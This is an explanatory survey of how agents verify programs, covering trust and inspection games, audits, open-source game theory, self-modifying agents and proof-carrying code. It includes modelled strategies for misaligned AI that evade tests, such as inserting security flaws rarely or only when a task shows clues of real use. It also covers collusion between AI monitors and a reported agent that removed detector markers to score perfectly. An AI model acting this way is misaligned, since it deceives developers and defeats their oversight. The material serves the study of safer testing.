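In the resulting equilibrium, Bob supplies the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice analyses the robot 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without analysing it. She gains about 3.4 on average and Bob about 17.2. Checking gives Alice an 8% chance of avoiding a loss of 25, which is worth 2 and again equals the amount that checking deducts from her payoff.

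Kovařík and colleagues prove that partial trust has this effect under two main conditions. Full cooperation must be valuable enough to Bob, and some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk. In this example, she risks 5 for each 1 she could gain under full trust, but only 2.5 under partial trust. An agent that can learn only how often a program misbehaves should therefore look for a way to rely on it less, such as limiting the sums it handles. The agent may end up relying on the program fully, but having the alternative makes the designer offer a better program.

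Sometimes it is better to learn less. In the password example, if the partner picks his password at random, a check that reveals only probabilities shows that every password is equally likely, which doesn't help a thief. The 2024 paper uses this idea to build a game in which learning the probabilities makes both players better off, while learning the exact action would not.

### Simulations that make mistakes

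A simulation can also be wrong. Suppose that in the original trust game it has probability β of showing the AI, Bobble, as cooperative when Bobble would defect. Even if Alice simulated every time, Bobble would earn 150β on average by defecting. If β is above 1/6, that is more than the 25 Bobble would earn by cooperating, so simulation can't deter Bobble and Alice should walk out. If β is 0.1, cooperation is still possible, but Alice has to simulate 93% of the time and Bobble defects 7.8% of the time.

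The theorems in the 2023 paper rule out errors like these. They also assume that the simulation covers every relevant part of the AI, that the AI can't tell when somebody is simulating it, and that only one side can simulate the other. (Programs that simulate each other can get stuck in a loop, which raises separate problems.) Alice must also interact with the same code she simulated. Other economists have relaxed some of these assumptions. The 2024 paper reviews models of espionage in which a player buys an unreliable signal of the other's action, and models in which paying more raises the chance of learning it.

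### Committing to check

In the trust game, the AI sometimes defects because Bobble knows that Alice would like to save the fee. Alice would do better if she could commit to checking. Suppose she pays the programmer in advance to roll a die and simulate the AI unless the die shows a six. She then checks with probability 5/6, the same as in equilibrium. If she raises that probability even slightly, Bobble strictly prefers to cooperate, so the AI never defects. Her average gain rises from 16.25 to about 19.2, although she checks only slightly more often.

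Alice's commitment has to be believable, because she still has a reason to break it. Once she expects the AI to cooperate, every simulation looks like a waste of $7,000.

Researchers have studied this problem through inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines these as games in which an inspector verifies that another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and quickly detect any that still happen. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

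Inspectors usually have too few inspections to cover every occasion, so they also have to decide when to use them. Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two months. The other party can violate the rules once, gaining 1 if it gets away with it and losing 1 if the inspector catches it. Let p be the probability that the inspection comes in the first month. Violating in the first month is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because the other party can violate safely in the second month if the inspection has already been used, and is deterred if it hasn't. The two choices are worth the same when p is 1/3, so the inspector should save the inspection for the second month two times out of three.

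*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a general version of this problem. An inspector who announces a random schedule and sticks to it uses the same schedule as one who doesn't, but the other party then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking them. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections that can raise false alarms, and finds that announcing the procedure leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

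The inspector announces the probabilities but not the dates, because if the party in the example knew that the inspection would come in the second month, it would break the rules in the first.

### Checking only when the other side reports trouble

Alice and the inspector choose when to check without help from the other side. A lender can do better by letting the borrower's report determine when to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a borrower whose project has an uncertain return that only the borrower can observe. An audit reveals the return without error but uses up resources. Before the project starts, the lender and borrower agree on what the borrower will pay and when an audit will take place.

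Suppose the return is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 120, the borrower owes 60 and an audit costs 5. If the return is 60 or more, the borrower pays the 60 and nobody audits. If it is 35, the borrower declares default, an auditor confirms the figure, and the lender receives at most the 30 left after paying for the audit. Audits take place 40% of the time, so they cost 2 on average, compared with 5 if every return were audited.

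The payment must be the same for every unaudited return. If the borrower owed more after a return of 110 than after one of 70, a borrower who had made 110 would claim to have made 70. When there is an audit, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than the fixed payment, or the borrower would have no reason to request the audit. Townsend proves that under his assumptions the best contract requires audits of only the lowest returns. An ordinary bond works this way, since it pays a fixed sum unless the firm goes bankrupt. So does an insurance policy with a deductible, since nobody has to verify losses too small to claim.

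A software supplier could work under a similar contract, which would set a fixed service level and require an investigation only when the supplier reports falling short of it. The agent would avoid most of the checking. However, the contract works only if the agent would notice service below that level, just as a lender notices a missing payment. A hidden fault that lets a program steal data would not trigger an investigation.

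Even auditing every default may be more than the lender needs. Suppose a borrower who falsely declares default saves 30 if there is no audit, and is 90 worse off if there is one because of a fine. The lie doesn't pay if

30(1 − a) ≤ 90a

where a is the probability of an audit. Auditing a quarter of all defaults is therefore enough, provided the borrower can pay the fine. Townsend shows that random audits can leave both sides better off than the best fixed rule, and he calls this a major criticism of the fixed rule that most of his paper analyses.

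Random and fixed audits both depend on the lender keeping to the agreement. If only borrowers who really can't pay declare default, the lender learns nothing from an audit and would rather not pay for one. Borrowers who can pay may then default too. Hvide and Leite, in *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, study lenders who can't commit to monitoring. Debt is still the best contract, but lenders are lenient and some borrowers default strategically. They consider this consistent with evidence on repayment and monitoring in credit markets, which suggests that mixed behaviour like that in the trust game also occurs between real lenders and borrowers.

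### Tests that the system may recognise

Simulating the AI would not help Alice if the AI could tell that it was in a sandbox. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what tests can show about an AI system that reacts to them in this way. The argument assumes only that the system behaves as if it were choosing its actions strategically, not that it is conscious or has real desires.

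If the system recognises every test and its goals concern only real use, it will pass all the tests and then pursue those goals. The agent therefore can't use a clean test record to predict how the system will behave in real use.

If the system can't tell a test from real use, and doesn't remember earlier tests, it has to behave the same way in both. *Computing Game Symmetries* gives a simple case. An AI that manages a user's money gets 1 for investing it and 3 for stealing it, and the user simulates it once before handing over the money. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) puts the best average payoff for the AI at 9/8. To see why, let x be the probability that it invests. It gets through the simulation with probability x, so on average it receives

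x × (x + 3(1 − x)) = x(3 − 2x)

The AI's expected payoff is highest when it invests with probability 3/4. It then steals from the user in about 19% of cases, compared with 100% if it could recognise the simulation. With two simulations, it does best by always investing.

Kovařík and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI that writes code. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the AI only if it passes them all. People then use it 10,000 times. The developer initially puts the chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to insert security flaws, at 50%. A misaligned AI that inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1% would almost certainly fail at least one test, so if the AI passed them all, the odds that it was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

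A strategic AI would choose a lower rate. If it gains nothing from honest work, it does best by inserting a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in use. After 1,000 clean tests, the developer should still think there is a 27% chance that the AI is misaligned. This is consistent with the 3/q rule for clean trials, which only supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, because the AI's rate is about 0.1%.

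If the developer ran 10,000 tests, this AI's best rate would fall to about one flaw in 10,000 tasks. It would still have a 37% chance of passing, but it would then insert about one flaw in use instead of ten. As in the trust game, more checking improves behaviour without making detection more likely.

If honest work has some value to the AI, the tests can deter it from inserting any flaws. With n tests, the AI does best by never inserting a flaw if an honest task is worth at least 1/(n + 1) as much to it as a flaw. With 1,000 tests, that fraction is about a thousandth.

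Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. If the developer can commit to a testing procedure, enough tests can either expose misaligned systems or discipline them as thoroughly as the developer wants. Without that commitment, testing helps only if the system can't be sure whether a task is real.

Real tests usually cover several kinds of task, which makes the tested system's best strategy harder to calculate. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a system might behave well in one kind of task so that it can misbehave in another. Finding its best strategy is NP-hard in general. Their fastest methods handled test designs with millions of possible situations in minutes. These methods found the best strategy whenever the researchers could determine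 it independently, but they aren't guaranteed to find it. A developer could use such calculations to compare test designs before running any tests, but would first have to guess the system's goals.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from these models that enough tests can make any system safe. A system may be able to cause harm in a way that looks like good behaviour to the developer. If so, a misaligned system would always prefer doing that to behaving well, and no number of tests would reveal the harm.

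Occasional clues that a task is real can also let an AI pass every test and still insert flaws. Suppose some real tasks contain a sign that never appears in a test, such as a date later than the release. The AI can insert a flaw whenever it sees the sign and behave well otherwise. If it gains nothing from honest work and faces 1,000 tests, this is its best strategy as long as the sign appears in at least one real task in 1,001. If the sign appears in 1% of real tasks, the AI inserts about 100 flaws in 10,000 uses, and more tests would not change that.

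Clues that appear only in tests do less damage. If many tests are recognisable but real tasks never are, an AI that sees no clue will conclude that the task is probably real and insert a flaw, so any test without a clue can catch it. Adding tests then helps, because more of them will lack a clue. Chen and colleagues also find that tests can expose misaligned systems that have partial information about whether a task is real. How much a developer can learn from testing therefore depends heavily on how often real tasks contain clues that they are real. Restricting the inputs that the system can receive in use, so that they look like the tests, may help more than adding tests.

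## Choosing what to check when the other program's code can be read

Alice could run Bobble's AI, but Bobble could not inspect her. If two programs can read each other's code, each designer has to decide what their program should look for, knowing that the other program is inspecting it too. Researchers study this with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that receive each other's source code before they move. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

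| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither program could read the other's code, both would defect. But if each can read the other's, a designer who swaps a cooperative program for a defecting one may also change what the other program does. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither designer can gain by replacing only their own program.

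Two copies of CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, form an equilibrium. If either player switches to a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1 instead of 2. The check takes one pass over the other program's text, but even an extra space makes it fail. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) considered exact comparison too fragile for practical use and proposed that programs use formal logic to reason about each other's behaviour.

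### Simulating a program that simulates back

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever moves. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

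When two of these programs meet, each nested run has probability ε of ending the chain, so a decision takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), they still cooperate if their values of ε differ.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that these simulations may take a long time. With ε at 0.05, about one decision in 22 takes more than 60 runs, and one in 100 takes more than 90. A larger ε shortens the chain of simulations but makes the program easier to exploit, because the program cooperates with probability ε even when its opponent always defects. When ε is 0.05, such an opponent earns 1.1 on average, still much less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. With these payoffs,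 cooperation is the best reply when ε is below 0.5.

The best ε depends on the price of a run and on how many opponents defect. Suppose one opponent in ten always defects, the rest are grounded FairBots, and each run costs 0.0003. Cooperating blindly with a defector loses 1, so the program's expected cost is about

0.9 × 0.0003/ε + 0.1 × ε

This is lowest when ε is about 0.05. If defectors were more common, a smaller ε and longer chains would be worthwhile.

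### Searching for a proof of cooperation

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because then it can't prove that a defector will cooperate. The opponent can be written in any language.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs must defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them got it right at first.

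Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". A proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can represent programs and proofs as numbers. It can therefore prove from the FairBots' code that if φ has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, which makes φ true. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it can also prove φ.

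The argument uses a sentence ψ that means "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referential sentences.

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that ψ has one. Combined with what ψ asserts, this gives a proof of φ.
2. A proof of φ makes both FairBots cooperate. So if ψ has a proof, φ is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is ψ itself, so the system has now proved ψ.
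4. Since ψ has a proof, φ is true by step 2.

This is a finite proof, so both FairBots can find it. The argument depends on the programs' design, which ensures that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation. It doesn't work for ordinary mathematical statements. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. By Löb's theorem, if the system can't prove the hypothesis, it also can't prove the safe-sounding statement that if the hypothesis has a proof, then it is true.

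A small change to the property being checked can reverse the outcome. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies with a large enough search limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than FairBot. A proof of defection would make them defect, so the same argument shows that such a proof exists. A designer who wants cooperation should therefore have the program look for evidence of cooperation rather than evidence of defection.

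### How much work the proof takes

The programs described by Critch and colleagues search for a proof by checking every string of symbols in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, so this method is impractical for all but the shortest proofs. Critch and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and expect their results to hold for provers that search more efficiently.

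Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a prover can be more efficient than mutual simulation if it first tries the statements that would resolve the circularity. For example, a FairBot that recognised that proving φ would make φ true could apply Löb's theorem directly. This is plausible for two FairBots, whose code is short and built for this argument, but much less plausible for a large program that nobody designed to be easy to reason about. Running such a program, by contrast, requires no insight into how it works.

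| Property to check | Program | Work | Exploited by a constant defector | Cooperates with the same design in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | CliqueBot | One pass over the code | Never | No |
| Cooperates when simulated | Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | About 20 nested runs | 5% of the time | Yes |
| Provably cooperates | FairBot | Proof search, exponential in proof length if done naively | Never | Yes, if the search is long enough |

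A designer can combine these checks. Since success in any one of them is enough to justify cooperating, the program should run them in increasing order of cost divided by probability of success. Suppose comparing the text costs 0.0001 and one opponent in ten is an exact copy, while simulation costs 0.006 and succeeds for eight opponents in ten. The ratios are 0.001 and 0.0075, so the program should compare the text first, even though that check usually fails.

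### Limiting the length of the proof

FairBot as described so far can't run on a real computer, because it searches forever if no proof exists. Critch therefore studied a version that stops and defects if it finds no proof of at most k symbols. The argument that two such programs cooperate could then fail, because the proof that they cooperate is partly about the number k and might itself be longer than k symbols.

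Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that the proof fits within the limit k once k is large enough. The reasoning is the same for every k, so a single proof of fixed length covers all values above some threshold. Applying it to a particular k requires writing out k, which takes only about log₂ k binary digits, or 40 when k is one trillion. The argument also needs proofs that certain shorter proofs exist, which add symbols, but those shorter proofs are also only about log₂ k symbols long. The total length therefore grows much more slowly than k.

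The theorem also covers different programs with different search limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program's limit must rise with the length of its opponent's code, because longer programs need longer proofs. If checking a proof inside the system takes work proportional to the proof's length, as Critch expects for well-designed provers, the limit has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code.

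The theorem establishes only that a threshold exists. It doesn't establish whether two FairBots need a limit of a million symbols or one far larger than any computer could search. In September 2026, Levine listed finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, along with a condition he calls internal domination, which the bounded theorem requires. Roughly, the proof system must be able to prove that the search limit eventually outgrows the lengths in the argument. While checking this problem for Levine, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in Critch's published proof, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

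*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem in Lean 4 for one system, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions. In that system, the cooperation of two bounded FairBots no longer depends on any unproved assumption, which seems to meet Levine's request for a proof in a specific system. The paper does not compute the threshold.

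Their proof suggests why that is difficult. Critch estimated that proving a proof exists takes work proportional to its length, but Duclaux and colleagues could prove only an upper limit that grows with the sixteenth power of the length. Even if every constant were 1 and the argument used proofs of only log₂ k symbols, the limit would not fall below k until k exceeded about 3 × 10^32. Because this is only an upper limit, the real threshold may be far lower. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

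### What the Lean proofs settle

The formalisation took about two months and is 159,000 lines long. Language models wrote most of it, and Lean checked every proof. A reader who wants to trust the results still has to examine the ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean. An earlier version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs, and an automated pipeline reproved 40 of its 45 results without help. The later version covers twelve programs, and Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens in 69 of the 78 possible pairings.

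One of these pairings, FairBot against CupodBot, was previously an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CupodBot, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the search limit.

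The work also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. With a large enough search limit, it actually defects against everyone. A proof that it will defect also proves the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" part is false, and the program then defects. Specialists misjudged a program of a few lines, so an agent should be wary of relying on its own informal reading of another program's code.

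### Proving that a search failed

The nine undecided pairings all depend on how hard it is to prove that a search found nothing. Suppose a program cooperates because it looked for a certain proof and failed to find one. FairBot can verify this cooperation only by proving, within its own limit, that the search failed.

Duclaux and colleagues show that this isn't always possible if both programs have the same limit. They consider AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. But if a proof of k symbols could always show that a search up to k symbols had failed, the system could use one to prove that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would then find that proof and cooperate, which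 is a contradiction.

Nobody knows how much longer such proofs have to be in general. For these nine pairings, finding the necessary proof would also show that the system can prove, in about k symbols, that none of its own proofs of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction. Whether it can do this is an open question in logic.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. A program called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. But FairBot defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and proving that the search fails may take too much computation. Two PrudentBots with equal search limits cooperate if a short enough proof exists and defect otherwise.

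A designer who wants other programs to verify theirs should make it cooperate when it finds a proof, rather than when it fails to find one, because a failed search leaves nothing to check except the fact that it failed.

### Reading only part of the code

Most programs reveal less than their full source code. Duclaux and colleagues study this with eight programs, each of which is told how likely it is to be facing each possible opponent. A program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would knowingly cooperate with is high enough. The researchers vary how much this information reveals, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity).

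If programs require only 50% confidence, full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at a level of 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the structure of the code. Requiring 80% confidence raises the behavioural threshold to 0.48. Programs that require certainty need to know their opponent's exact identity. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation at or above the relevant threshold, and none did below it. These thresholds come from a small, hand-picked set of programs, so they shouldn't be applied to real software.

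How much an agent reads matters less than whether what it reads constrains the other program's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading code doesn't help if both designers can always change what their program does without changing what the other program reads. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, so both programs defect. For example, reading a program's name, licence and comments doesn't help if its designer can make it defect without changing them.

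Cooperation between programs can also be harmful. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, the two may cooperate by keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that people who design oversight should control what such systems can learn about each other. Access to code that would help an agent check its partner could also help the two collude.

### When the players pay for their own computation

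So far, the payoffs in this game have not depended on how much computation checking takes. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) reduces players' payoffs according to how much computing time is used. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015) lets payoffs depend more generally on the complexity of a player's program.

Even a small penalty can remove an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Halpern and Pass consider a version in which randomising carries a larger penalty than playing a fixed move. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every fixed move does just as well on average and carries a smaller penalty, so a player should stop randomising. But the opponent can then beat the fixed move, so the game no longer has an equilibrium.

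Mutual cooperation between two FairBots also stops being an equilibrium if each search reduces its designer's payoff by any amount c > 0. Each designer then earns 2 − c. A designer who switches to CooperateBot, which always cooperates without checking, still receives cooperation and earns 2. The other designer can then replace FairBot with a program that always defects and earn 3.

Some checking can survive if the designers randomise. If they can choose only among these three programs and c is below 0.5, there is an equilibrium with these probabilities:

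| Program | Probability | With c = 0.1 | With c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| CooperateBot | 1/2 − c | 40% | 49% |
| Constant defector | c | 10% | 1% |

All three programs earn 2 − 2c on average. FairBot does better than CooperateBot only against a defector, where it saves 1, so defectors must appear with probability c for that saving to offset the search. As in the trust game, lowering c leads to less defection rather than more checking. Adding other programs to the list could change these figures. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

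CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so its check also verifies that the other program is checking. If one designer switches to CooperateBot to save the cost of the comparison, the other program detects the different text and defects. Two CliqueBots therefore remain in equilibrium as long as the comparison costs less than 1. FairBot accepts any program that will cooperate with it, which makes it more flexible but lets other programs benefit from its checks without running their own.

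### Checking a successor

A program that can read code may also be able to rewrite its own. It then has to decide what to verify about the new version before handing over control, and it can't rely on a later check if the new version controls what happens next.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, has the strictest rule. It runs an initial program while searching for proofs about possible rewrites of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It adopts a rewrite only after proving that switching now has a higher expected payoff than continuing to search. The comparison includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also determines when to stop searching.

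This can require a great deal of knowledge. Suppose a machine earns 10 an hour and has 100 hours left. It has found a rewrite that earns 12 an hour but stops all further searching. Switching now yields 1,200. If it searches for one more hour, it has some probability p of finding a rewrite that earns 15 an hour, and otherwise uses the one it has. Waiting then yields

10 + 99 × (12 + 3p) = 1,198 + 297p

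The machine should switch now only if p is below about 0.7%. It therefore has to prove both that the rewrite works and something about the likely results of a search it hasn't run. It also needs a formal description of its hardware, environment and goals.

A successor may also be too capable for its predecessor to predict. Anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play just as well by making those moves. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies how an agent can have reason to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. The agent has to verify a general property of the successor instead, such as "it acts only after proving that the action is safe".

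Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that uses the same proof system. To trust the successor's proofs, the agent has to prove that if there is a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so it still needs the individual proofs that the general property was supposed to make unnecessary.

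The agent can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker proof system that its own system can prove reliable. But the successor then has to give its own successor a still weaker system. With ten systems of increasing strength, a chain that starts with the strongest allows only nine successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces a paper that looks for ways to pass on the same goals and decision-making method indefinitely. It calls the paper's technical solutions partial, and says that the field lacks both a satisfactory version for agents that reason with probabilities and a good one for agents with limited resources.

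Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system starts with a coding agent built on a fixed, existing language model and keeps an archive of the agent's versions. It repeatedly selects a version, has that version modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

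No Gödel machine has produced comparable results, because proving that a change to a coding agent will be useful is far beyond current methods. To get their results, Zhang and colleagues gave up any guarantee that a change is an improvement. The archive keeps some versions that score worse than their predecessors, because they may lead to better ones later. The tests cover only what somebody thought to measure. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop claiming that it had run tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

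That version could edit the evidence used to judge it, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. A designer can keep the detector and its records where the agent can't write to them. It is much easier to prove that the agent never writes to these files than to prove that it is a better programmer. Once that is proved, the designer can use tests to measure the improvement, because the agent can't tamper with the records.

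## Having the checked system supply the proof

An agent can ask a program's supplier for a certificate, which is a proof or other evidence that is much easier to check than to find. In the delegation example, a perfect check is worth 4.5 to an agent that is 95% confident, so it wouldn't spend 100 to find a proof itself. If the supplier finds the proof and the agent can check it for 0.01, the agent's net gain is 4.49.

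### Finding a proof and checking one

Suppose someone wants to find two primes whose product is 8,633. Dividing by each prime in turn gives the answer on the 24th attempt, at 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors take a split second to verify but are practically impossible to find.

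NP is the class of problems whose solutions have short evidence of this kind. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes such a proof as an exchange between a prover that may take exponential time and a verifier that takes only polynomial time. The verifier reads the proof without querying the prover.

Checking isn't always easier than producing, though. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product would struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Wei says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the code for a site like Instagram takes a team years to write, while anyone can quickly verify that the site works. A quick check can show that the pages load, but not that the code is free of security holes.

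The first two difficulties disappear if the producer has to supply evidence. Whoever multiplied the primes can provide them, and the checker then only has to multiply them and test that each is prime. An agent that wants a program that halts can reject any program whose proof of halting it can't follow.

Proving that a program has no security holes is harder, because the claim covers every input and may have no short certificate. Confirming that a particular hole exists is easier. Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people could use one AI system to point out possible bugs in another's code, since confirming a bug takes less effort than finding it. This helps the agent reject bad code, but confirming one bug doesn't rule out others. An agent that needs a guarantee should therefore ask for a program built to be easy to prove safe, instead of looking for faults in a finished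 one.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, which is code that comes with a proof of its own safety. The goal was to let an operating-system kernel run code from untrusted users. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier proves that the program obeys it.

The kernel works out from the program's code which statement has to be true, instead of relying on the supplier to state it, and then checks that the proof proves that statement. For the faulty `store` program, the statement would be "if i < 10, then i lies between 0 and 9", which is false when i = −1 and therefore has no proof. If the supplier changes the test to `0 <= i < 10`, the proof is trivial. Suppliers can often add a test like this to make a proof easier, though this makes the program slightly slower.

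If somebody tampers with the code on its way to the kernel, the statement that must be proved usually changes, and the proof no longer matches it. Altered code can pass the check only if it is still safe.

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network traffic an application receives. Their prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no human help, and the kernel took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check each proof. Finding a proof therefore took at least 2,000 times as long as checking it. The proofs were about three times as large as the code.

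After the check, a filter can run at full speed without further tests. For one filter, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with an interpreter that tests every memory access, and after 28,000 packets compared with a method that inserts tests into the code. At the recorded rate of 1,000 packets a second, this takes about one second and half a minute, respectively.

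The kernel's designers still have to trust the safety policy, its description of the processor and the proof checker, which was about five pages of C. The filters were also unusually easy to verify because they contained no loops. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula later doubted that proving programs safe after writing them would scale to realistic sizes. He thought it more promising to have a compiler build the proof while translating the program, because the compiler already has the evidence that the original program was safe.

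### Asking questions when a proof is too long to read

Some claims have no known proof short enough for the agent to read. An interactive proof can still convince the agent by letting it ask questions that a dishonest prover probably can't answer.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures, so that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, renames its points at random, and asks the prover which network was picked. A powerful enough prover can always answer correctly if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

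The most useful interactive proofs turn a claim about a huge number of cases into a claim about one randomly chosen point. Suppose a supplier has counted how many of the four combinations of true and false values for x and y make "x or y" true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all four combinations is the count. The correct count is 3, but the supplier dishonestly claims 4.

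1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The honest reply is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support a total of 4, the supplier must send something else, such as 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The supplier's formula gives 11, although the true sum is 6.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y when x is 5. The supplier needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as y + 5.
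4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and the supplier's formula gives 12. The verifier works out x + y − xy at this one point, gets −23 and rejects the claim.

The false claim can pass only if a random number falls where a false line crosses the true one. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, and a prime of 2^61 − 1 gives about 2 × 10^18 numbers to choose from. With 100 variables there would be 2^100 combinations but only 100 rounds of questions. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, has an interactive proof.

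Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, use this approach to certify a model checker's answers. An untrusted server decides whether a system has a property and sends the client a record of its operations. The client asks about random points instead of repeating the operations. When the server had up to 15 minutes to produce its proof, the client never needed more than 3.6 seconds, and its chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about 1 in 4 million.

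This saving requires more work from the server. Finding an answer took it 5.84 times as long on average as it took NuSMV, an established model checker, and proving the answer took a further 1 to 2.8 times as long as finding it. The server therefore seems to do very roughly 12 to 22 times as much work as NuSMV would. An agent with a fast computer of its own should probably run NuSMV instead. The client's work grows with the length of the server's record, and in the worst case that length is exponential in the size of the problem.

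Thaler observed in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) that the prover's extra work had long been the main obstacle to delegating computations in this way. His protocol reduced that work to a constant factor for computations with a sufficiently regular structure.

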